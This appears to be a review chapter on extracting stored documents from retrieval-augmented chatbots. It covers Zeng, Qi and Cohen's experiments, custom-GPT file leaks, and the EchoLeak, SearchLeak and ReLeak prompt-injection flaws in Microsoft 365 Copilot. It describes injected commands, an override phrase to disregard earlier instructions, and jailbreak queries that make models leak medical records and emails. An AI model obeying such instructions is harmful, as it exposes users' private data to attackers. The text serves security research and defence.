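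A separate experiment tested for memorised text in GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. The 5,000 prompts contained phrases that typically come before personal details, and no command. Without retrieval, the model produced 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers from its training data. With the medical database connected, it produced two addresses and one phone number. This reduction is the "good" in the paper's title. With random characters added to the prompt instead of documents, the model produced 62 addresses and 17 phone numbers, so the longer prompt explains only part of the reduction.

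When the database itself held emails from the World Wide Web Consortium, the model produced 17 phone numbers from its training data and 65 from the database. That was fewer memorised numbers than before, but about three times as many phone numbers in total.

In another test, the researchers gave the model the first 100 tokens of 1,000 training emails. It closely reproduced the continuation of 213 without retrieval, and of between 33 and 70 with it. (The text reports a fall to "fewer than 40", which overlooks the 70 that the model reproduced when the database held Wikipedia articles.)

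### Fetching more documents per query

A larger *k* puts more documents in front of the model, so it might be expected to increase the leak in proportion. Zeng and colleagues tested *k* = 1, 2 and 4. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on Enron:

| *k* | Different emails fetched (untargeted) | Exact excerpts (untargeted) | Near-copies (untargeted) | Personal items (targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
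| 1 | 239 | 118 | 121 | 200 |
| 2 | 475 | 123 | 213 | 224 |
| 4 | 921 | 101 | 240 | 147 |

The untargeted attack fetched almost four times as many emails at *k* = 4 as at *k* = 1, but produced fewer exact excerpts. The targeted attack obtained fewer personal items. Near-copies doubled, with most of the increase between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2. The paper concludes that a larger *k* does not substantially increase leakage. On Enron, this fits the results for exact excerpts and personal items better than those for near-copies. On the medical database, the number of targeted records rose with *k*.

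Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models could not handle so much text coherently and repeated only parts of one document. The share of fetched emails that GPT-3.5 closely copied did fall, from 51% at *k* = 1 to 26% at *k* = 4. However, the counts suggest a second cause, which is that GPT-3.5 more often copied nothing when the prompt held more documents. The number of prompts that produced any near-copy dropped from 125 to 89, though those 89 yielded an average of about 2.7 near-copies each, up from one. Llama-2-7B followed the same pattern.

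The limit therefore depends on the model and the command as well as on *k*. Lyu and colleagues found that, with their own attack, leakage from Llama-2-7B kept growing up to *k* = 9, and later experiments on other models used even larger values.

### Why a longer command fetched less

Zeng and colleagues also compared commands of different lengths. The table shows their untargeted results with Llama-2-7B.

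| What the command asks for | Medical: different records fetched | Medical: near-copies | Enron: different emails fetched | Enron: near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 442 | 12 | 482 | 68 |
| To repeat, in one word | 434 | 19 | 486 | 67 |
| To repeat, politely | 392 | 18 | 484 | 70 |
| To repeat all the context | 332 | 108 | 476 | 110 |
| To disregard earlier commands and repeat all the input | 266 | 46 | 439 | 53 |

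The shortest commands worked barely better than no command, probably because they left unclear what the model should repeat. On Enron, the model produced 68 near-copies without a command and 110 with the best one, so not all of the 110 were due to the command.

The longest command fetched the least varied documents. Because the system embeds the command along with the anchor, a long command that is the same every time makes all the queries more alike. As a simplification, treat the query's embedding *q* as a weighted average of the anchor's embedding *a* and the command's embedding *c*:

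$$q=(1-w)\,a+w\,c$$

Here *w* is the weight of the command. Suppose that *c* and the anchors of two different queries all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, meaning that the texts have nothing in common. The similarity of the two queries is then

$$\cos(q_1,q_2)=\frac{w^2}{(1-w)^2+w^2}$$

If the command's weight *w* is its share of the words, a five-word command after an eleven-word anchor has a *w* of about 0.31, and the two queries have a similarity of 0.17. With an eleven-word command, *w* is 0.5 and the similarity rises to 0.5. The more similar the queries are, the more often the system fetches the same documents for both.

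Compared with no command, the longest one reduced the variety of fetched documents by 40% in the untargeted attack on the medical database and by 30% in the targeted attack on Enron. The reduction was under 10% in the targeted medical attack and the untargeted Enron attack, possibly because their anchors were more distinctive for the database they were searching. Disease names separate medical records well, whereas random web text has little to do with any of them, and phrases that introduce phone numbers are already similar to each other.

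Less variety explains only part of the weaker result. If Llama-2-7B had copied the 266 medical records at the same rate as with the request to repeat the context, it would have produced about 87 near-copies instead of 46. So about a third of the shortfall came from the search, and the rest from the model copying less of what it received. The longest command was also the only one that tried to override earlier instructions. Qi and colleagues later found that such a command had the lowest success rate of the four they compared, which they attribute to safety mechanisms built into the models.

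A longer command can still be better if its extra words tell the model exactly what to output. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked a system that turns documents into a graph of linked facts. On the Enron emails, the usual request to repeat the context extracted one personal item from 250 targeted queries. A request for a full list of the people, things and relationships the system had retrieved, with complete descriptions, extracted 727 items. The replies repeated 3,854 passages word for word, but only 27 came from the original emails, and the rest came from descriptions a language model had written when the operator built the graph. An attacker could collect hundreds of personal details here without getting many of the documents behind them.

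### From items to whole records

In the ordinary retrieval systems that Zeng and colleagues attacked, personal details often leaked together with the documents that contained them. In one of their published examples, the reply included the sender's work, home and mobile numbers along with the rest of an email inviting colleagues out for drinks or a film, down to a remark about a healing leg. Another reply reproduced a message from a 19-year-old with two pituitary tumours and daily headaches.

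The model did not always copy stored text exactly. One patient's stored message named an illness incompletely, as "spinal muscular", and the model's reply changed this to "spinal muscular atrophy". The added word may well be correct, but the attacker could not tell that the patient had never written it.

Some of the 208 near-copies from Enron may be incomplete emails, since the ROUGE-L threshold accepts partial copies. But the untargeted attack returned long stretches of stored text without looking for any particular item. It used the same command that the targeted attack used to collect phone numbers, and only the anchor text differed. So there was already no sharp line between entity extraction and document extraction when Zeng and colleagues published their paper in August 2024.

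In these experiments, a plain request was enough to extract whole documents rather than individual items, a step that Cohen and colleagues attribute to jailbreaking. The researchers tested protective system prompts only in their work on memorised training data, so the models here had no instruction to keep the documents private. An experiment has to compare a jailbreak with the same plain request, on the same system and with the same number of queries, to show what the jailbreak adds.

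## Copying whole passages by plain instruction, in the laboratory and in products

Zeng and colleagues obtained hundreds of stored emails and medical records with a short request to repeat the context. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, sent a similar request to ten open models and then attacked a commercial product. They attribute the leak to the training that makes a chatbot useful by teaching it to do what a user asks. (This Harvard-led team is separate from the one behind the 2026 benchmark of extraction attacks, whose first author is also called Qi.)

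### Ten models and one request

The retrieval database held 1,165 English Wikipedia articles, totaling about 1,569,000 words. Every article dated from after November 1, 2023, so the models had probably not seen the text in training and could not recite it from memory. For anchor text, the researchers used 230 long questions from WikiQA, a collection published in 2015. They chose old questions, which were unlikely to match the new articles, to imitate an attacker who knows nothing about the database.

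The command asked the model to copy, word for word, everything before the question in its prompt. It included no role-play or attempt to cancel earlier instructions. The models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their developers had trained them for safety, so the models could refuse some malicious requests.

Qi and colleagues compared each reply with the passages the system had just fetched. Their main measure was the overlap score ROUGE-L, on a scale where 100 is a perfect copy. Zeng and colleagues' threshold for a near-copy would be 50 on this scale. The score measures how closely a reply copies the fetched passages, but not how much of the database an attacker would obtain.

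| Size class | Average ROUGE-L score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Llama-2-Chat 80.4, Mistral 79.1 |
| About 13 billion | Llama-2-Chat 83.6, Mixtral 80.9, WizardLM 74.9, Vicuna 70.5, SOLAR 46.1 |
| About 70 billion | Qwen1.5 99.2, Llama-2-Chat 89.6, Platypus2 83.4 |

The highest score in each class rose with size, from 80 to 84 to 99. But models of similar size differed widely, and SOLAR copied far less than either of the smallest models. The three versions of Llama-2 make a fairer comparison because they belong to one family. Their scores rose from 80 to 90 as the number of parameters grew tenfold. In the untargeted attack by Zeng and colleagues, however, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 produced more near-copies of emails than the 7-billion-parameter version, but fewer of medical records.

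### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning had a much larger effect than size. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then tune it on examples of requests and suitable replies so that it learns to carry out requests. Qi and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of four models (two Llama-2 models, Mistral and Mixtral). The tuned versions scored 65.76 points higher on average. They averaged about 81 in the main test, so the base versions must have averaged about 15.

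A base model given three patient records and asked to copy them might instead write a fourth, because that is a plausible continuation of the text. Its low score reflects a failure to follow the request rather than caution. If leaks happened mainly because models refuse too little, base models should have leaked the most, since they have had no training in refusing. The tuned versions leaked far more, even though they had some safety training. The comparison cannot separate the effects of instruction training and safety training, but safety training would be expected to reduce copying, so the effect of learning to follow instructions may be even larger than 66 points.

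A base model would answer patients' questions badly, so an operator can't avoid the problem by choosing one. The researchers also tried an operator instruction telling a newer model, Llama 3, not to repeat anything from the context, but the copying barely changed.

### Longer passages, more passages and familiar text

The operator decides how long the stored pieces are and how many the system fetches. Qi and colleagues varied both with Mistral-7B. The system fetched 1, 2, 4 or 8 pieces for each question, and the researchers tried six piece lengths with each number, so the maximum amount of stored text the model received ranged from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They then counted how many characters of the stored text the model reproduced in unbroken runs. The count rose with both the length and the number of pieces.

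The model copied more when the same total amount of text came in a few long pieces. It copied considerably more from one piece of up to 4,096 tokens than from eight pieces of up to 512. The researchers suggest that a long piece is more coherent and therefore easier to follow. Also, when a piece broke off in mid-sentence, the model tended to continue the sentence instead of moving on to the next piece. To check this, the researchers split the articles only at the ends of sentences, and the model copied more in all four configurations they tried. On this evidence, a clinic that stores each record whole would leak more readable text than one whose software cuts records at a fixed length.

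These results seem to conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues, who got fewer exact excerpts from GPT-3.5 when the system fetched four emails instead of two. But the two teams used different models and texts, and they counted different things. The total number of copied characters can grow even if the model copies a smaller share of what it receives, or copies from fewer of the documents.

The position of the command also mattered. In a typical system, the fetched text comes first and the user's question last, so the model has to go back to the beginning of the prompt to start copying. Mistral copied more when the researchers placed the command before the stored text. When they placed it among 16 pieces of that text, the model copied least if the command was in the middle. An attacker can't normally choose the position, because the operator's template fixes it.

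To test the effect of familiar text, the researchers replaced the Wikipedia articles with the *Harry Potter* novels, which the models had probably seen in training. The ROUGE-L score rose by 12.4 points for the smallest Llama-2 model, 10.1 for the middle one and 5.7 for the largest, or 9.42 on average. The researchers suggest that a model copies text more easily if it has already partly learned it. But they also replaced the WikiQA questions, which had little to do with the Wikipedia articles, with questions that GPT-4 wrote about the novels. The novels also lack the lists and headings of encyclopedia articles. Any of these differences could have contributed to the increase. The main finding does not depend on familiarity, since the models also copied new articles with scores of around 80 or more in most cases.

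### Twenty-five custom GPTs

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has adapted by writing instructions and uploading files for it to search when it answers. OpenAI introduced them in November 2023 and runs a store where builders can publish them. In early 2024, Qi and colleagues picked 25 custom GPTs at random from fields with sensitive data, including medicine, law, finance and cybersecurity.

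The request that had worked on the open models failed on the GPTs, which either printed nothing or replied that they could not fulfil it. The researchers then got GPTs to reveal their system prompts, which showed that each one could use a built-in tool to search its files. When asked to run this search on a given subject and print the full result, all 25 GPTs leaked stored text, 17 on the first query and the other 8 on the second. Each query yielded about 750 words on average. The researchers did not need to know what the files contained, because the GPTs wrote the anchor questions themselves when asked for questions about their field.

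The 100% success rate means that every GPT leaked at least some of the text in its files, but not necessarily all of it. Because the files belonged to other people, it was hard to confirm that every leaked passage was genuine.

Under the broad definition, the new request was a jailbreak, because it got the GPTs to do a task they had refused a moment earlier. It was still an ordinary instruction, without the invented characters or strings of odd symbols that people often associate with jailbreaks. The test shows that the wording of a request can determine whether anything leaks, so a refusal of the plainest request is weak evidence that stored files are safe.

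### How much of a database 100 queries can recover

The researchers next tried to rebuild a whole text. They chose a public GPT whose builder had uploaded all seven *Harry Potter* novels, and tried to extract the first, which has about 77,000 words. They also built a GPT from the 1,569,000 words of Wikipedia articles. Each attack used 100 queries. They then removed repeated passages and divided the length of the remaining text by the length of the original.

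| | First *Harry Potter* novel | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the original | 77,000 | 1,569,000 |
| Share recovered | 41.73% | 3.22% |
| Words recovered (approximate) | 32,000 | 51,000 |

The share of text recovered was 13 times higher for the novel, but the attack on Wikipedia recovered more words. A hundred replies of 750 words each hold only 75,000 words, which is 97% of the novel but less than 5% of the Wikipedia collection.

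Replies also overlap, and they overlap more often in a small text. As a rough model, suppose that each reply contains *w* words from a random place in a text of *W* words. After *n* queries, the expected share recovered is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{w}{W}\right)^{n}$$

With *w* = 750 and *n* = 100, this gives 62% for the novel and 4.7% for Wikipedia. The real attacks extracted about two-thirds of the predicted share in both cases. The close agreement is partly luck, because the 750 words are an average from the 25 other GPTs and real queries don't retrieve passages at random. Still, the model suggests that size alone can explain most of the difference between 42% and 3%.

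The attack on the novel produced fewer words than the one on Wikipedia, although two other differences between them should have helped it. Its questions covered every chapter, while the Wikipedia questions covered whatever topics the GPT generated, and the novel was probably in the model's training data. The other six novels may have hindered the attack, since a question about a character could retrieve a passage from any of them.

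According to the same formula, an attacker would need about 235 queries to recover 90% of the novel and about 4,800 to recover 90% of the Wikipedia articles. But an attacker who copied only 3% of a database of a million patients would still have the records of 30,000 people.

### What later work found in custom GPTs

In a larger study, *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) found file-extraction methods that hardly depended on what the model would write. They started from descriptions of 651,022 custom GPTs, collected in July 2024. Of these GPTs, 23.79% had uploaded files, with an average of four each.

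The researchers tested 450 of the GPTs with files. Of these, 296 had Code Interpreter switched on, which lets ChatGPT write and run programs, and 284 of those (95.95%) let an ordinary user download the original files. None of the 154 GPTs without the tool did so. OpenAI had restricted downloads to the builder, but users could exploit a gap in its access check through Code Interpreter. Of the 12 GPTs with the tool that withstood the attack, six had a technical fault that blocked all downloads, and six had instructions from their builders not to disclose the files. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 80,000 GPTs were exposed.

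An attacker who downloads a file this way gets an exact copy of the whole file at once, without the limit of 750 words per query. The researchers reviewed 566 of the PDF files they obtained and found explicit copyright notices in 163. The leaked files included textbooks from major publishers and internal documents from a publicly traded company.

ChatGPT's servers also sent the full text of some files to the user's browser while a GPT was searching them. This affected 55.3% of the files in the GPTs tested. No instruction to the model could have prevented it, because the servers sent the text separately from the model's reply.

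The researchers used these leaks as a reliable record of each GPT's files to check what GPTs reveal when someone simply asks. The file names in the replies were accurate 84% of the time for GPTs with Code Interpreter and 65% for those without it. Some GPTs listed only part of their files, and others listed files that did not exist. Earlier studies that counted any plausible file name as a leak may therefore have overstated their success.

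Shen and colleagues reported the problems to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report. OpenAI may have changed the service since they tested it, so their figures may no longer apply. Usage limits can also slow an attacker. Each of the researchers' paid accounts could send 40 prompts every three hours, so the 4,800 queries needed for most of the Wikipedia collection would take one account about 15 days.

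### An email that gave orders to Copilot

In all the attacks so far, the attacker typed the query and read the reply. With EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, an outsider could steal a company's data by sending an email. Copilot is an assistant for office work that answers only the company's own employees. It can search an employee's emails, files and chat history, so its retrieval database is whatever that employee has permission to open. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the account by the team that found the flaw.

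Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, divide the attack into stages. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and the system fetches the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions in the email and copies sensitive information from its prompt into a web address in its reply. The employee's software automatically contacts that address, as it would to display a picture, which sends the information to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

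In this indirect injection, the two parts of an attack query come from different people. The employee's question decides what the system fetches, and the attacker's email supplies the command. The attacker cannot see the reply, so a leak requires one more step than it does in the clinic's chatbot:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{email and secret fetched}) \times P(\text{model obeys}\mid\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{text gets out}\mid\text{model obeys})$$

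The researchers increased the first probability by writing a long email that touched on many common work topics, so that many different questions would fetch it. They increased the last by getting past several of Microsoft's protections, including a filter for malicious instructions and restrictions on links and outside images.

An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's prompt at that moment. Ravia lists the chat history, the documents fetched for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is much less than the employee's whole mailbox, because the attacker did not control the question, but a single password or contract price can be worth more than a thousand routine emails. The demonstration targeted the most sensitive item available, which makes it closer to entity extraction than to copying a database.

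In January 2025, Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a demonstrated flaw in a widely used product. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft installed a full fix on its own servers in May and published its notice on June 11, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the notice, which rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and states that Microsoft had fully fixed it, that users needed to do nothing, and that nobody had exploited it. The public register GCVE (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation.

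Most of the known changes affect what enters the prompt. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming external content, and reportedly gave organisations ways to exclude external messages from some of Copilot's answers. These measures make the attack harder, but they do not teach the model to distinguish an employee's request from an instruction in a fetched email.

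EchoLeak was new in that the victim did not have to do anything unusual. Reddy and Gujral write that prompt injection had been largely theoretical before EchoLeak, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. There, too, an email caused Copilot to collect sensitive information from the inbox, but the user had to click a link to send it out. Willison (2025), commenting on Aim Security's disclosure, counted about a dozen products with flaws of this general type.

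### Further Copilot flaws in 2026

In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack that exploited the same weakness in Copilot. The attacker's link led to a genuine Microsoft address and contained a search query with instructions in it. After one click, Copilot followed the instructions, searched the victim's emails and sent out what it found, such as the subject line of a message containing a security code.

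Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak required a click, but it let the attacker control the search. An attacker using EchoLeak had to wait for the employee to ask a question that happened to fetch something valuable. With SearchLeak, the attacker wrote both the anchor text and the command. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and fixed it. There was no public evidence of active exploitation when the details came out, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026).

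On December 3, 2026, the team that had discovered EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, announced three more flaws that attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything (Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*). Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that each attack began with an unread email, which Copilot fetched when the employee asked an ordinary question. One attack got information out through images, another through documents that Copilot created, and the third through Copilot's ability to run program code. Microsoft fixed the flaws between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak.

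In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the obstacles were filters and browser restrictions around the model. Neither Ravia nor Varonis describes the model refusing an instruction. Ravia considers the strength of GPT-4, Copilot's model, part of the problem, because a model that can carry out an employee's complicated requests can also carry out an attacker's. Instruction tuning likewise made the open models in the laboratory better at carrying out an attacker's requests, and those attacks had no safety refusal to overcome either.

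## A jailbroken medical chatbot gives up its documents

In September 2024, Cohen and colleagues published an attack that copied most of a medical chatbot's database, and in the best case 98.8% of it. It is their main evidence that jailbreaking lets an attacker escalate to document extraction. Earlier attacks had already copied whole passages with plain requests, but none had come close to emptying a database. The experiments show fairly clearly why this one recovered so much. They show much less about the part played by the jailbreak. (The other half of the paper concerns escalation in scale, with an email that copies itself from one simulated AI email assistant to the next and collects private data at each.)

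The researchers built the chatbot themselves to avoid exposing anyone's data or copying an operator's property. Its database held 1,000 dialogues picked at random from HealthCareMagic.

### An attacker who knows the embedding algorithm

The attacker can be any user of the chatbot and doesn't need to know what it stores. Cohen and colleagues consider this less demanding than the requirements for membership inference and entity extraction. Their comparison leaves out the untargeted attack by Zeng and colleagues, which also assumed nothing about the contents.

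In another respect, this attacker needs more. They must know the chatbot's embedding algorithm, and a chat window gives no sign of that.

### Making the whole query land on a target

Every query starts with the same command, about 40 words long, for the model to play an assistant interested in all the documents in its prompt, return every one of them in a structured format, and ignore the text that follows. That text is a suffix of apparently meaningless tokens, which serves as the anchor text.

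For each query, the attacker picks a target, which is a point in the space of embeddings, and searches for a suffix that brings the query close to it. Cohen and colleagues call a success a collision. If *c* is the command, *s* the suffix, *t* the target and *e* the embedding algorithm, a collision means that

$$\cos\big(e(c\oplus s),\,t\big)>\tau$$

where *τ* is a threshold the attacker sets. The search works by trial and error. The attacker's computer changes a piece of the suffix, recomputes the embedding and keeps the change if the query has moved closer to the target. All of this happens before the chatbot receives anything. The collision doesn't have to be exact, because the system returns the *k* nearest documents however far away they are.

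The chatbot then fetches *k* documents, and the model returns some or all of them. The attacker adds any new ones to the collection, picks another target and repeats the cycle.

The search also addresses a problem that Zeng and colleagues encountered, that a long fixed command makes all the queries alike. The attacker computes the embedding of the command and suffix together, and so searches for a suffix that offsets the command's effect on the embedding. Without such a search, the weighted-average calculation gives a similarity of 0.8 for two queries with the same 40-word command and unrelated 20-word anchors.

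### Three ways to choose a target

Cohen and colleagues compared three methods, each with 800 queries.

The random method has no target. The attacker adds 20 random tokens after the command and sends the result. This served as a baseline for what an attacker could get without steering.

In the second method, the attacker targets embeddings that resemble those of ordinary English. The researchers computed embeddings for 2,000 Enron emails and worked out the average and spread of each of the 768 numbers in an embedding. They then made up 800 new embeddings by drawing each number from a bell curve with that position's average and spread, and searched for a suffix to match each embedding. Because they drew the numbers independently, whereas the numbers in a real embedding vary together, a made-up embedding may not correspond to any text a person would write.

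Before each query in the adaptive method, the attacker averages the embeddings of all the documents extracted so far to get their centroid. The attacker then moves a random point until it is very unlike the centroid and uses that point as the next target.

The three-record clinic shows why this might work. Suppose the attacker already has Anna Berg's record, with embedding (0.6, 0.8), and Tom Reyes's, with embedding (1, 0). The centroid is (0.8, 0.4). The point least like it lies in exactly the opposite direction, at about (−0.89, −0.45) if its length is 1. The similarities to this target are

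$$\text{Berg: }-0.89\qquad \text{Reyes: }-0.89\qquad \text{Sato: }-0.45$$

All three are negative, but Mina Sato's record has the highest value, so a system with *k* = 1 would fetch the one record that the attacker lacks. The attacker didn't need to know that it was about a rash. (In practice there may be no text whose embedding lies exactly opposite the centroid, so the search gets as close as it can.)

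### What the attack recovered

The main measure was the extraction rate, the number of different documents obtained divided by the 1,000 in the database. Its definition includes no minimum for how closely a returned document must match the stored one, whereas Zeng and colleagues and He and colleagues used thresholds.

The standard set-up used the adaptive method, *k* = 20, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model, and the GTE-base embedding algorithm. The researchers then changed one component at a time.

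| Component changed | Setting | Extraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Random tokens | under 20% |
| | Resembling ordinary English | under 20% |
| | Adaptive | 80.6% |
| Context size | *k* = 5 | 43.4% |
| | *k* = 10 | 64.5% |
| | *k* = 20 | 80.6% |
| Embedding algorithm | GTE-small (384 numbers) | 91.0% |
| | GTE-base (768) | 80.6% |
| | GTE-large (1,024) | 80.4% |
| | Nomic (768) | 90.9% |
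| | MPNet (768) | 98.8% |
| Model | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.9% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 73.6% (corrected) |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.6% (corrected) |

The choice of target made the largest difference. With the same command, model and number of queries, the adaptive method recovered at least four times as many documents as either alternative.

The number of documents the attacker missed depended on the embedding algorithm. The attacker missed 12 of the 1,000 documents with MPNet and 194 with GTE-base, although both produce embeddings of 768 numbers. Within the GTE family, the attacker copied the most documents with the smallest version and almost equal numbers with the two larger ones. So an operator can't judge the risk from the length of the embeddings. The paper doesn't explain the differences, but one possibility is that some algorithms spread texts out more evenly, which would make it easier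 to aim a query at an unexplored area.

Cohen and colleagues' abstract misstates the range of these figures as 80% to 99.8%. The highest rate in the results is 98.8%, which also fits the 18.2-point gap they report between MPNet and GTE-base. The 80% figure is misleading too, because the range covers only the comparison of embedding algorithms. With a smaller *k* or an older model, the same attack recovered about 43%.

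The text also almost certainly swaps the rates for two models. It gives 73.6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 80.6% for GPT-4o mini, but Flash scored 80.6% in the other experiments with identical settings and returned more documents per query than GPT-4o mini. The table above therefore lists Flash at 80.6% and GPT-4o mini at 73.6%.

### Documents in and documents out

With *k* = 20, each model received 20 dialogues per query. Flash returned 18.36 of them on average, GPT-4o mini 15.05 and Gemini 1.0 Pro only 4.06. The extraction rates follow the number of documents that came out:

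| Run | Documents fetched per query | Documents returned per query | Extraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 20 | 4.06 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | at most 5 | 43.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | at most 10 | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 15.05 | 73.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20 | 18.36 | 80.6% |

The first two rows are especially close. The attacker gained no more when Gemini 1.0 Pro was given 20 documents, of which it returned about four, than when Flash was given five. That is what one would expect if the older model mostly returned the top-ranked documents.

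The table also helps explain why *k* mattered so much here but made little difference in the study by Zeng and colleagues. The models in that study copied a shrinking share of the prompt as it grew, much as Gemini 1.0 Pro returned only a small part of what it received. Flash returned 92% of 20 documents, so most of the additional text reached the attacker. Cohen and colleagues varied *k* only with Flash, and might well have found the same weak effect as Zeng and colleagues if they had varied it with Gemini 1.0 Pro.

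Zhang and colleagues later found a similar pattern across several attacks and newer models. On a given database, the variety of documents fetched hardly depended on the model, but the amount attackers could get the model to repeat varied greatly between models.

### Why 16,000 slots did not cover 1,000 documents

At *k* = 20, the 800 queries provided 16,000 retrieval slots, enough to fetch every document 16 times, but the attacker missed about a fifth of the database. The attacker missed more at *k* = 5, where 4,000 slots returned only 434 different documents.

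The formula for random coverage, which also served for the *Harry Potter* novel, shows how unusual this is. If each query fetched *k* documents at random from a database of *n*, it would miss a given document with probability 1 − *k*/*n*. The expected share of the database fetched at least once in *N* queries would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{N}$$

For *k* = 5, *n* = 1,000 and *N* = 800, this gives 1 − 0.995<sup>800</sup>, or 98.2%. The formula gives over 99.9% for *k* = 10 and practically 100% for *k* = 20. The observed rates were 43.4%, 64.5% and 80.6%, respectively.

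Incomplete copying can't account for the gap. If Flash had left out 8% of the documents at *k* = 5, as it did at *k* = 20, uniform fetching would still have produced 97.5%. The system must have fetched some documents repeatedly and others never. For instance, if 400 of the dialogues had filled 99% of the 4,000 slots and the other 600 had shared the remaining 40, the attacker would have obtained about 440 documents, close to the actual 434.

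That picture is too simple in one respect, because a larger *k* also reaches documents that never rank in the top five. If the same 400 dialogues had kept 99% of the slots at *k* = 10, the extraction rate would have risen only to about 47%, but it rose to 64.5%. Sending more queries of the same kind at a small *k* may therefore not be a good substitute for a larger *k*.

Most of the documents the attacker received were repeats. Flash returned 18.36 documents per reply, or about 14,700 over the 800 queries, of which 806 were distinct. The attacker received each of these 18 times on average.

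Qi and colleagues identified one cause in their 2026 benchmark of extraction attacks. The adaptive method moves each new query away from the documents already extracted, but not from earlier queries, so all the queries could be nearly identical and still be far from those documents. The centroid makes this more likely as the attack goes on, because adding one document to an average of several hundred hardly changes it. The next target may therefore be close to the last one.

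They tested the explanation by adding a rule that each query must also differ from the ones before it. They measured the share of retrieval slots that returned a document not fetched before, averaged over four databases. The rule raised this share from 60.9% to 67.2% for the adaptive method. The share rose more for a version of the English-like method, from 56.9% to 71.8%.

Before the rule, the adaptive method was only four points ahead of English-like targets, whereas in the original study it had recovered over four times as many documents. The benchmark measured what the system fetched, while the original study measured what the model repeated. Qi and colleagues also modelled English on Wikipedia text instead of business emails, and most of their databases held far more than 1,000 documents, which left more new ones to find. They attribute the success of the English-like targets to their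 similarity to the stored texts. The fourfold advantage may therefore owe as much to a poor set of English-like targets in the original study as to the adaptive method itself.

### From a thousand documents to a hundred thousand

An extraction rate depends heavily on the size of the database. However well an attacker steers, *N* queries cannot fetch more than *N* × *k* documents, so the rate has a ceiling:

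$$\text{extraction rate}\le\frac{N\times k}{n}$$

For 1,000 documents, 16,000 slots put this ceiling far above 100%, so it has no effect. For 100,000 documents, roughly the size of the collection the researchers sampled from, the same slots could cover at most 16%, and uniform fetching would cover 14.8%. Qi and colleagues found that 60.9% of the adaptive method's slots brought in something new. At that rate, the slots would cover a little under 10% of the documents, and the share extracted would be lower if the model failed to copy some of them.

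Ten percent of 100,000 is still about 10,000 patients' dialogues. That is many more than the 806 in the actual experiment, because fewer slots go to documents the attacker already has.

An attacker would need at least 4,030 queries to obtain 80.6% of 100,000 documents, even if no document were retrieved twice. If the queries retrieved documents uniformly at random, the attacker would need about 8,200. If repeats were as frequent, relative to the size of the database, as in the original experiment, the attacker would need 80,000.

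Constructing the queries also takes time. In *Pirates of the RAG*, Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024) reran the attack on their own systems and took about 16 to 19 minutes to construct each query. At 18.6 minutes per query, 800 queries take about ten days and 80,000 take almost three years on one such machine. The times depend on the hardware, and an attacker could use several computers, but the search is slow compared with pasting in random web text.

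*Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), on systems that retrieve images and scanned documents, likewise argues that percentage coverage reflects an attack's length at least as much as its quality. In its experiments, the last 500 of 2,500 queries added only a fifth to a third as much coverage as the first 500, although much of the database remained unextracted. A more informative measure is how often the model reveals a document once the system has retrieved it, because sending more queries doesn't improve that figure.

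### The attack on other chatbots

Di Maio and colleagues tested the attack on three chatbots, each with 1,000 stored pieces of text. One held patients' dialogues from HealthCareMagic, another held Wikipedia passages, and the third held biomedical passages. They allowed 300 queries and used a smaller *k* of 5 for the dialogues and Wikipedia and 3 for the biomedical passages. They counted a piece as leaked if its ROUGE-L overlap with a stolen text was at least 0.5.

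They also tested an attacker who did not know the embedding algorithm and built the queries with a different one. For comparison, they ran the untargeted attack by Zeng and colleagues, which takes its anchors from random web text. Each cell gives the share of the database that the system fetched, followed by the share that leaked.

| Stored texts | Attack by Cohen and colleagues | Same attack, embedding algorithm unknown | Random web text |
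|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' dialogues | 38.0% / 37.6% | 27.5% / 25.1% | 37.8% / 37.8% |
| Wikipedia | 16.8% / 14.6% | 4.9% / 3.3% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| Biomedical | 28.5% / 26.0% | 15.9% / 8.9% | 21.4% / 17.0% |

The attack worked on all three systems, but its success depended on the collection. If the systems had fetched documents uniformly, the queries would have covered 78% of the first two databases and 59% of the third. Coverage fell short of this because the same documents were again fetched repeatedly. The result for patients' dialogues, 37.6% from 300 queries, is not far below the 43.4% that Cohen and colleagues obtained from 800 queries at the same *k*. This small gap suggests that the early queries extract most of the documents, although the systems compared used different embedding algorithms and models.

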